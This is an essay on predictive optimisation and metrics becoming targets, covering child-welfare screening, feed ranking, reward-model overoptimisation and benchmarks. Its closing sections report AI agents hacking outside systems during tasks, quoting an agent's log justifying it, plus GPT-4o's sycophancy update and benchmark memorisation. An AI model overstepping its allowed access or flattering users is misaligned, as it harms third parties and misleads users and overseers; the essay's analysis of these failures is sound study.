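Wang and colleagues report some evidence for all 56 combinations of system and shortcoming, but in 34 of them, including all seven for Velogica, it is only partial or circumstantial. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied heavily, account for 12 of the 22 combinations with concrete evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research. A company's secrecy is a good reason to demand evidence from it, but doesn't show that its product has a particular fault.

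### A driving licence in West Dakota

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with an imaginary state, West Dakota, which abolishes its minimum driving age of 16. Applicants still take a driving test, but a model also predicts each one's chance of an accident in the next year, and the state refuses a licence to those at high risk. West Dakota expects to cut accidents among teenage drivers by 15 per cent while licensing 10 per cent more teenagers.

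Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors, so the scheme disadvantages poorer teenagers and some racial groups. Removing these inputs would probably make the model less accurate, so a team that judges its work by accuracy has a reason to keep them.

Families also lose the ability to plan. Under the old rule, parents knew years ahead when a child could apply, and could decide when to buy a car or whether to move somewhere without a school bus. Now they have to wait for the score, and would have to even if the model were perfectly accurate.

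A teenager who fails the evaluation learns only that the model uses a broad range of data, including behaviour at school. She can appeal, but she doesn't know what to dispute. Adding a thousand more inputs might improve the predictions and make her appeal even harder.

The scheme eventually fails at safety too. Accidents are rare, so the developers trained the model partly on speeding violations. Their data also included nobody under 16. Teenagers who pass start to think they are safe drivers and take more risks.

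Wang and colleagues invented these consequences, so the story isn't evidence that a real scheme would go wrong. An age limit also has faults, since it stops a careful 15-year-old from driving and lets a reckless 17-year-old apply. But the example separates aims that are easy to confuse. Analysts can measure some kinds of fairness from a model's predictions, but not predictability or the right to contest a decision, which depend on the procedure around the model. A model tested on past cases would have the same accuracy whether or not West Dakota allowed appeals.

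### Screening reports about children

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the county's screening tool helps staff decide whether to investigate the family. In 2017 its developers compared its accuracy to that of a mammogram. They said it was 77 per cent accurate at predicting whether a child would enter care within two years if staff investigated the report, and 73 per cent accurate at predicting another report if staff did not investigate. The developers later found that these estimates were too high because of data leakage, which occurs when a model has access during development to information it should not have.

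Neither figure measures how well the tool predicts maltreatment, which nobody can observe for every child. The authorities decide which children to place in care, so a model that predicted placement perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. A second report may come from a neighbour with a grudge. The score can also be self-fulfilling if it prompts an investigation, because officials who investigate a family are more likely to remove a child.

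The tool relies on records from public services, which contain little about parents who can pay for private therapy, so it may partly predict poverty. This matters for the county's choice of response because the score can be high both for a family that can't afford food, which needs material help, and for a child who is being beaten, who needs protection.

Wang and colleagues cite research that found a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the tool's recommendations, wider than before the county introduced the tool. A software fault also gave some families the wrong scores, and they couldn't object because they didn't know about the fault. Some families who felt watched may have withdrawn from community networks that could have helped them.

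A county has to weigh the danger of missing an abused child against the harm of investigating innocent parents, and it cannot work out how from an accuracy of 77 per cent. But staff must choose which reports to investigate whether or not they use the tool, so its faults don't show that children or parents would be better off if the county stopped using it.

### A narrower conclusion

In their 2023 draft, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the journal version (2024), they say instead that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms", a phrase already in the draft's introduction. In both versions, they hold that developers should have to show that their systems are not harmful. Wang and colleagues' project page still describes such systems as illegitimate by default.

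The narrower conclusion is easier to defend because one can test it by comparing developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency with what their systems achieve. A judgement about legitimacy also requires a view of when an institution may exercise power over people, and the draft deliberately didn't adopt one. It also acknowledged harmless uses, such as a travel agency predicting who might soon want a holiday.

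### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) made the best-known argument for using predictions in policy. It describes one policymaker considering a rain dance to end a drought and another deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

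They express the difference mathematically. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of changing the decision is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the decision's direct effect on the payoff, such as keeping dry. This effect depends on the outcome, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the decision's effect on the payoff through changing the outcome, so estimating it requires knowledge of causes. For an umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the first term remains, whereas for a rain dance the first term is zero.

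Their real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good to patients who die within a year. Using 65,395 operations paid for by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused. They then tested the model on another 32,695 operations. Of the 1 per cent of patients it ranked as riskiest, 43.5 per cent died in that period, compared with about 4 per cent of all patients. (The text gives 56 per cent, but the table's 43.5 fits their other figures.)

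Giving the operations of the riskiest 10 per cent of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or 3.7 for each futile operation avoided. If Medicare did this only for the riskiest 1 per cent, the ratio would be about 1.5.

Wang and colleagues object that the model doesn't predict who would benefit most from surgery, and that some patients would accept the risk if asked. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, finding that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. The example therefore still shows that prediction can be useful, though not that a model should overrule a patient.

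Wang and colleagues say they found no real problem where the best intervention could be chosen without causal modelling. Allegheny's decision is clearly not an umbrella problem, because investigating a family changes what happens to it. But a forecast can still help with a decision that also requires knowledge of causes, and the formula allows for both.

The formula also takes π as known, and the aims belong in π. If getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, taking one makes sense when the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. If getting wet is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Two people with the same perfect forecast of 30 per cent can therefore reasonably do different things. Similarly, a better mortality model doesn't settle whether Medicare should accept 1.5 postponed operations for each futile one, or 3.7.

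### The payoff hidden in accuracy

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a designer who maximises accuracy is still choosing a payoff, one in which all correct decisions are equally valuable and all mistakes are equally bad. A lender with that payoff approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay.

Suppose a lender earns £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £400 on one that goes bad. It should then lend only to people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. For an applicant with a 60 per cent chance, predicting repayment is more accurate than predicting default, but approving the loan would lose £100 on average. The applicant has different gains and losses from the lender's, which might include a ruined credit record if she defaults.

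Gupta and colleagues studied such differences using data on German credit applicants. They first found the lending policies that best combined accuracy with equal opportunity, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. They then calculated the lender's expected profit and the benefit to each group of applicants under these policies. The policies covered only a small part of the available range of profit and benefits, and many were worse than policies found by optimising profit and benefits directly.

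How much profit the lender gave up for fairness also depended heavily on how fairness was defined. With a separate approval threshold for each group, the lender could do nearly as well as possible for the worst-off group and keep about 98 per cent of its maximum profit. Removing the whole gap in benefits between groups left it with less than 75 per cent. Gupta and colleagues chose the values of the gains and losses themselves, so these percentages don't describe real borrowers. They also note that the usual predictive measures of fairness are the right ones under some payoffs. But a lender can't know whether its own payoffs are among them until it has stated them.

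### What the model would replace

In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang defend prediction by examining the alternative, which is to choose whom to help by category, as American social programmes mostly do. Officials pick the characteristics that should count, divide them at thresholds such as an income limit, and decide how to combine them.

Such rules are easy to read, but the reasons for them are often unclear, which Johnson and Zhang (2019) call a transparency paradox in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*. Local housing authorities tend to put veterans ahead of households that spend more than 30 per cent of their income on rent, although helping those households is arguably closer to the purpose of housing aid. According to the McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, homelessness often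 ranks below age and disability, which Johnson takes as a sign that groups representing older and disabled people may have more political power. A model that predicted homelessness would prioritise people at high risk even if they were unpopular, such as those with drug problems.

Categories can also exclude people who qualify. For example, school districts require parents to prove through a long procedure that a child has a disability, and parents with little time or know-how may give up. Johnson and Zhang suggest that a model could use existing administrative records instead. Allegheny's experience is a reason for caution, because whether a person appears in those records depends on which services they have used.

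Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas worked out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning. This is a good argument that officials need not choose between crude categories and an opaque model, but it is a weaker defense of existing rules, which Wang and colleagues accept are rarely tested. A fair comparison would measure a model against the rule it would replace, as *A Baseline that Matters* does for algorithms that allocate social support.

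### Whether a model makes people state their aims

If Johnson and Zhang are right, a designer has to specify what a programme is for before a model can rank anyone. *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* (Coyle and Weller, 2020) makes this argument about policy in general, and suggests that having to state objectives explicitly may expose hidden trade-offs. Wang and colleagues think predictive optimisation hides such trade-offs. It seems to "remove politics from policymaking", because officials can present the most accurate rule as the correct one.

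Automating a decision can expose a disagreement about its aim or hide it. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle imagines a government offering emergency loans to businesses. Ministers can set the conditions without agreeing whether the purpose is to save jobs or to get the money back. To automate the decision, they would have to choose one aim or give each a weight. But a contractor might train a model on past repayments, because those are the records it has, and report that the model is 90 per cent accurate without anyone having discussed jobs.

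Training a model requires someone to choose a target, but it doesn't require anyone to explain why that target is right or what harm its errors do. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, write that designers also make value judgements when they set the constraints and list the available decisions. For example, if Allegheny County's only options are to investigate a family or not, paying the family's rent is excluded, however carefully the county chooses its target.

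Coyle and Weller are therefore most likely right when there are several plausible targets, the choice between them visibly changes who benefits, and people who can object hear about it before the system is in use. The critics are most likely right when there is one convenient label, a supplier or technical team chooses it, and officials see only an accuracy figure. CarCorp was closer to the second situation, since the target depended largely on what data was available and nobody debated whether it was fair. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a similar risk in American agencies, where design choices can decide many people's cases without the public notice and comment that the law requires for rules.

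Britain's school grades in 2020 show that it matters when an algorithm's objective is made public. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. The algorithm gave most weight to each school's past results, which kept grades from rising overall but penalised excellent pupils at schools that usually did badly. Small classes were exempt, which spared many private schools. The algorithm had a precise objective, but the government hadn't stated it publicly beforehand. Coyle thinks that if it had, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. Instead, the trade-off became visible only after thousands of pupils had received lower grades, and the government abandoned the results within days.

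### When vagueness helps

Coyle doesn't assume that stating every aim would improve politics. People who disagree about whether prison should punish or rehabilitate can still agree on sentencing guidelines. If they had to settle the purpose first, they might never agree on the guidelines.

Wang and colleagues give a similar defence of the rules for distributing the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. Healthcare workers got early access partly because they were at high risk and partly because people thought they deserved it. Other essential workers had priority because they kept the economy running, and people with weak immune systems because infection was more dangerous for them. A ranking by predicted risk of death would have ignored who deserved priority and who kept the economy running. The categories were also simple enough for people to debate, and officials could revise them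 as supplies changed.

The critics object that predictive optimisation conceals aims, but they praise a rule that mixed several aims without ranking them. These views are in some tension, though they are compatible if the critics want public argument over the rule, whether or not it ends in a precise objective. A model could also support such argument if officials published several possible targets and showed whom each would favour.

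Leaving aims vague is much less attractive when the people who lose from it have no part in the compromise. A voucher scheme that favours veterans over homeless people may satisfy everyone at the meeting because no homeless people were there. When the aims are vague, the stronger groups don't have to justify their priority. This suggests leaving aims vague only when people can understand the resulting rule, the affected groups have a say in it, and someone checks whom it has left out.

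### A better model or more staff

Even when the target is well chosen, prediction may not be worth its cost. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a model is a policy change, which institutions should compare with other uses of the same money and staff. The results so far are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The programme combined predictions with advice, so the trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study found that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out had little or no effect.

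In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) offer a way to compare the benefit of a better predictive model with the benefit of screening more people. They consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off people in a population but can screen only a limited number of people, and they measure success by the share of the worst-off it screens. The *prediction-access ratio* is the gain in that share from screening more people divided by the gain from predicting better.

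In a hypothetical group of 1,000 jobseekers, 200 will be unemployed the longest. The employment office can interview 200 people, and its model explains 25 per cent of the variation in outcomes. If outcomes and errors are normally distributed, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' formula gives these results.

| Change | People interviewed | At-risk people found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 87 |
| Model explains 45% of the variation | 200 | 109 |
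| Office doubles its interviews | 400 | 138 |

Doubling the interviews finds 51 more people and improving the model finds 22 more, so the ratio of the first gain to the second is above 2. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that for small changes this ratio is at least 1 whenever the model explains between 15 and 85 per cent of the variation and the agency can screen no more people than are at risk. Many existing systems fall near the bottom of that range, at about 20 per cent. They call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because improving it is most valuable when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as are at risk.

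They also examined records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, whose outcomes don't follow the simple distributions the theory assumes. The main results still held, and the advantage of extra screening was even greater for larger changes.

The ratio compares screening an extra percentage point of people with explaining an extra percentage point of variation. These may have very different prices, so a ratio above 1 does not by itself mean that an agency should hire staff. If the 200 extra interviews cost €50 each, or €10,000 in total, the better model is worth buying only if it costs less than about €4,000. For a national agency with a million jobseekers, the same expansion would cost €10 million, while the model might cost little more than it would for the small office. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore keep costs separate from the ratio and leave agencies to supply their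 own figures.

Their measure of success also contains an aim. It credits the agency for every at-risk person it screens and treats screening anyone else as harmless. That assumption is reasonable when screening leads to an offer of help finding work. In Allegheny County, doubling capacity would mean investigating twice as many families, and the measure would not count the harm to parents who had done nothing wrong.

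## Feeds and language models trained on a score

Allegheny County's model gives a family a score, and staff then decide what to do. In a social media feed or a chatbot, software makes that decision too. Developers choose a score, and the software searches for the posts or answers that will score highest. Law schools and Kenyan phone users had to study a formula before they could exploit it, but an automated search can find a formula's weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

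Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that deep learning turns a measure into a target by definition. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, θ, to reduce a cost function J(θ), which usually measures the network's errors on the training data. Training can't start until someone has chosen J, whereas a school can record test scores without rewarding anyone for them.

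Deep learning always makes a measure into a target, which is the condition in Strathern's slogan, but the measure does not always fail. A network trained to recognise handwritten digits usually reads new digits well, because its errors on labelled examples are very close to what its designers care about. The measure is more likely to fail when the goal is a helpful answer or an evening well spent, because these are harder to label.

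Developers can also raise the pressure almost at will. A head teacher can push staff only so far, but a developer with enough computing power can train a model for longer, or generate 60,000 answers instead of four and keep the highest-scoring one. Searching that many answers can turn up the rare, extreme errors that matter in the theorems about heavy tails.

### How a feed ranks posts

About 42 million people use X, formerly Twitter, each day. They write some 400 million posts, but each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company wants to keep them entertained so that they see more advertisements, but software can't use that aim alone to decide which of two posts to show first. Platforms therefore rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing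 time.

Twitter published its formula for ranking posts in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the software predicts the probability that a user will respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predicted reply counts for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

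Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. A user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it, so the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154. The same user has a 3 per cent chance of liking a provocative political post but a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30 and appears above the photograph.

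The 2023 formula also gave a large weight to the chance that a user would mark a post as uninteresting, which gave people some control over their feeds. X released newer code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to xAI's *x algorithm*, a single large model now makes the predictions and has replaced nearly all the hand-written rules, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

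### Why people may watch more than they want to

In 2012 Google wrote that it took longer viewing times on YouTube as a sign that people liked what they found there. Thomas and Uminsky also cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who says that focusing on viewing time favoured conspiracy theories. Viewers who believe that all other media are lying to them have a reason to stay on YouTube.

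Google's inference relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this assumption would mislead even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

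Their model gives each user a considered side and an impulsive side. After each post, the considered side still wants more with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) posts. Each of these is worth v, while spending the same time on something else would be worth W. Once the considered side has had enough, the impulsive side keeps the user scrolling with probability p after each post, and every extra post wastes time worth W. The average number of posts per visit, T, and the user's average net benefit, S, are then

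T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A user who expects S to be negative stays away. The table shows the results of the formulas for a platform where v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| Content that is harder to stop watching (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
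| Content that is harder still to stop watching (q = 0.9, p = 0.85) | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe only the number of posts, so it would count the second and third rows as equal successes, although one change helped the user and the other took away most of the benefit. In the last row, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts without warning. They prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

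Content that is hard to stop watching is often also more enjoyable. When the model accounts for this, the user's benefit rises and then falls as engagement increases, which is overoptimisation. Whether engagement is a good guide to benefit therefore depends on the kind of content, and the length of a visit doesn't show which kind the platform is serving.

The model treats the considered side's preferences as the real ones, which is a judgement about people rather than a finding. It also assumes that users know how much a visit will benefit them. If they do, return visits are better evidence of benefit than long visits, but they show only that the benefit is above zero. If users overestimate the benefit, they may keep returning to something that makes them worse off.

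### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) tested how engagement differs from stated preferences on real feeds. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

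People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter ranks them, so it is important to compare the algorithm's selection with a chronological feed. The table shows the difference between the two in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
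| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so engagement had some value as a proxy. It failed on politics, where people preferred the tweets a chronological feed would have shown them. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so a team that looked only at usage would have seen an improvement.

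Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences therefore made the feed less hostile overall but may have given each side a more one-sided view. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

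The re-ranking was exploratory, and about half the tweets it could choose from had already been picked for engagement, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for polite ones from opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past some.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in a later study of 715 American users, whose feeds they collected in September and October 2024. They compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30). But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans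 (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. If someone replies to a post in order to argue with it, a formula that weights replies heavily will show them more posts to argue with. This explanation is tentative because the engagement data came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism experimentally.

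A feed may also change what its users want, which would make their stated preferences a less independent standard for judging it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 active users of X, who used either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that those with the algorithmic feed engaged more and adopted more conservative policy priorities. Earlier large experiments, including one with Meta, found little change in political attitudes when people switched to a chronological feed, so the effect may depend on the platform or on what people had already seen.

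### Reward models and the best of many answers

Language models raise a similar problem. Developers want answers that are helpful and true, but having people judge millions of them would be too slow and expensive. So they ask people to compare a limited number of answers, then train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score then becomes the language model's target.

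The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one the reward model rates highest. A larger n means more optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning instead repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how far such a score could rise before quality suffered. Because human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, the OpenAI researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They could then optimise a proxy's score as hard as they liked and check the gold score at every step.

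The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far the selected answers had moved from what the language model would normally write. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score for best-of-n follows

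R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it wears off. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice as large. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve. A gold score of 0 is the average for the language model's ordinary answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence, in nats | Gold score |
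|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. For reinforcement learning, the researchers found a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d). They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data.

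Larger reward models and more training data both delayed or softened the decline, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early.

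If the reward model's errors had been like ordinary luck in an entrance test, harder selection would have kept raising the gold score, though by less than the proxy score indicated. The gold score fell instead, so either the errors must have had a different distribution, or optimisation must have led to answers unlike any the reward model had learned to judge.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reported that, in tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning at the time could typically move a model by roughly 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to go as far. These were models of the GPT-3 generation, so a developer can't use this figure or the fitted coefficients to decide when to stop training a current model. The gold model was also only a model of people's preferences, and those preferences can differ from what is good for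 them.

Automated judges can still be exploited. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite research showing that language models used as judges favour longer answers and respond to citations and formatting whether or not the content is correct. Thomas and Uminsky describe a cruder version of this fault in older essay-grading software, used in at least 22 American states, which gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish containing sophisticated words.

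### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025 OpenAI found that rewarding a model partly for its users' approval could make it sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

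OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The weight given to each signal shapes the final model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

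The company's early assessment is that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because the update combined them, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good before release, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. By Sunday 27 April, the model's sycophancy was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

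The user trial failed for much the same reason that accuracy tests failed to expose the flaw in the health-care model that predicted cost. The update rewarded answers that users approved of, and the trial then measured whether users approved, so a flattering model could pass both. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source, but this case may not support a general rule. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't say how often their doubts have been wrong.

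### When a benchmark becomes the goal

Developers compare language models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems with a score. Benchmarks are now part of the competition to sell models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) note in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where each developer chooses which results to highlight.

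A benchmark can become a poor measure of a model's ability in several ways, some of which involve no dishonesty. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers. They may also choose training methods because these raise the score, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

These problems can combine with flaws in the test, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark tests whether a model can fix real faults in public software, and the best models were scoring around 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Landgrebe and Smith recount that the company had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. Models from several developers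 could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the whole benchmark was probably less flawed than that. But those problems determine which of the best models scores highest. If a test rejects every correct solution except the official one, a model that has memorised that solution has an advantage over one that can fix the fault but hasn't memorised it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore partly reflect a better memory of the test.

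SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark that includes private software. When it came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, whereas comparable models had scored above 70 per cent on the older benchmark. The new problems were also longer and harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much memorisation had raised the older scores.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Landgrebe and Smith cite research which found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best version's rating. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Suppose a company enters 20 equally good versions, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 19 points above the versions' true level, an advantage that a rival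 entering only one version doesn't get.

### Why rankings may survive when scores do not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, first author of the strategic classification paper, has also written a book about benchmarks. Hardt (2025) lists the usual complaints: fixed tests narrow what researchers work on, competition encourages gaming, and models exploit accidental patterns in the data, so their scores misrepresent what they can do. The distortion is worst in comparisons between machines and people. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

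In 2012 a neural network's large lead on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, began the rise of deep learning, which proved useful far beyond that benchmark. This is puzzling if competition ruins a measure, because decades of competition on a few public tests should then have produced models that were good at little else.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that the order of models holds up much better than their scores. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a small and heavily used set of pictures, mostly kept their order on ImageNet, and their order on ImageNet carried over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but made from messy web material and otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the order was the same. The models' accuracy,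 however, changed from one dataset to another.

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of gaming, if everyone can inflate a score by the same amount, the scores become wrong but the ranking stays right. Competition on ImageNet may have worked this way, because the researchers all had the same pictures to train on and the same chance to tune their models to the test.

Language models meet that condition less well. Their developers train on different data, so one model may have seen far more of a benchmark than another, and Chatbot Arena gave some companies more opportunities to practise than others. The evidence from pictures is therefore a good reason not to dismiss all rankings, but a weaker reason to trust a small difference between two current models. Developers can also run the same test in different ways, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that choices at each stage of testing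 make any two scores hard to compare.

A reliable ranking is sufficient for a company choosing between two coding assistants, but not for a regulator deciding whether a medical system is accurate enough. The regulator needs to know how often the system will be wrong, and that error rate does not carry over from one dataset to another.

### Acemoglu's distorted intelligence

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks narrow scores also cause more serious failures. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into outside systems in separate incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that developers are producing "distorted intelligence" by training models to maximise user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results. He disagrees with the many people who took the incidents as a sign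 that AI was becoming too powerful to control.

He argues that training on an imperfect score rewards anything that raises it, including cheating and flattery. He also argues that the damage spreads, because developers adjust the same large model for coding, then for legal work, then for mathematics, instead of building a separate system for each. He suspects that each round fits the model too closely to one score and distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he admits that nobody can know this because the models are complex and opaque.

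There is fairly good evidence that a score can keep improving while the behaviour it stands for gets worse. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task. In one reasoning log, an agent described the attack as outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a "willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The reward-model experiments and the GPT-4o update show the same thing on a smaller scale.

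But the log doesn't show which part of training led to the attack. It includes what other agents were doing as well as the task, so copying may have played a part. It also shows that the model could describe the limit it was about to cross. Training may therefore have given too little weight to staying within limits, which developers might correct by improving the reward rather than by using rewards less.

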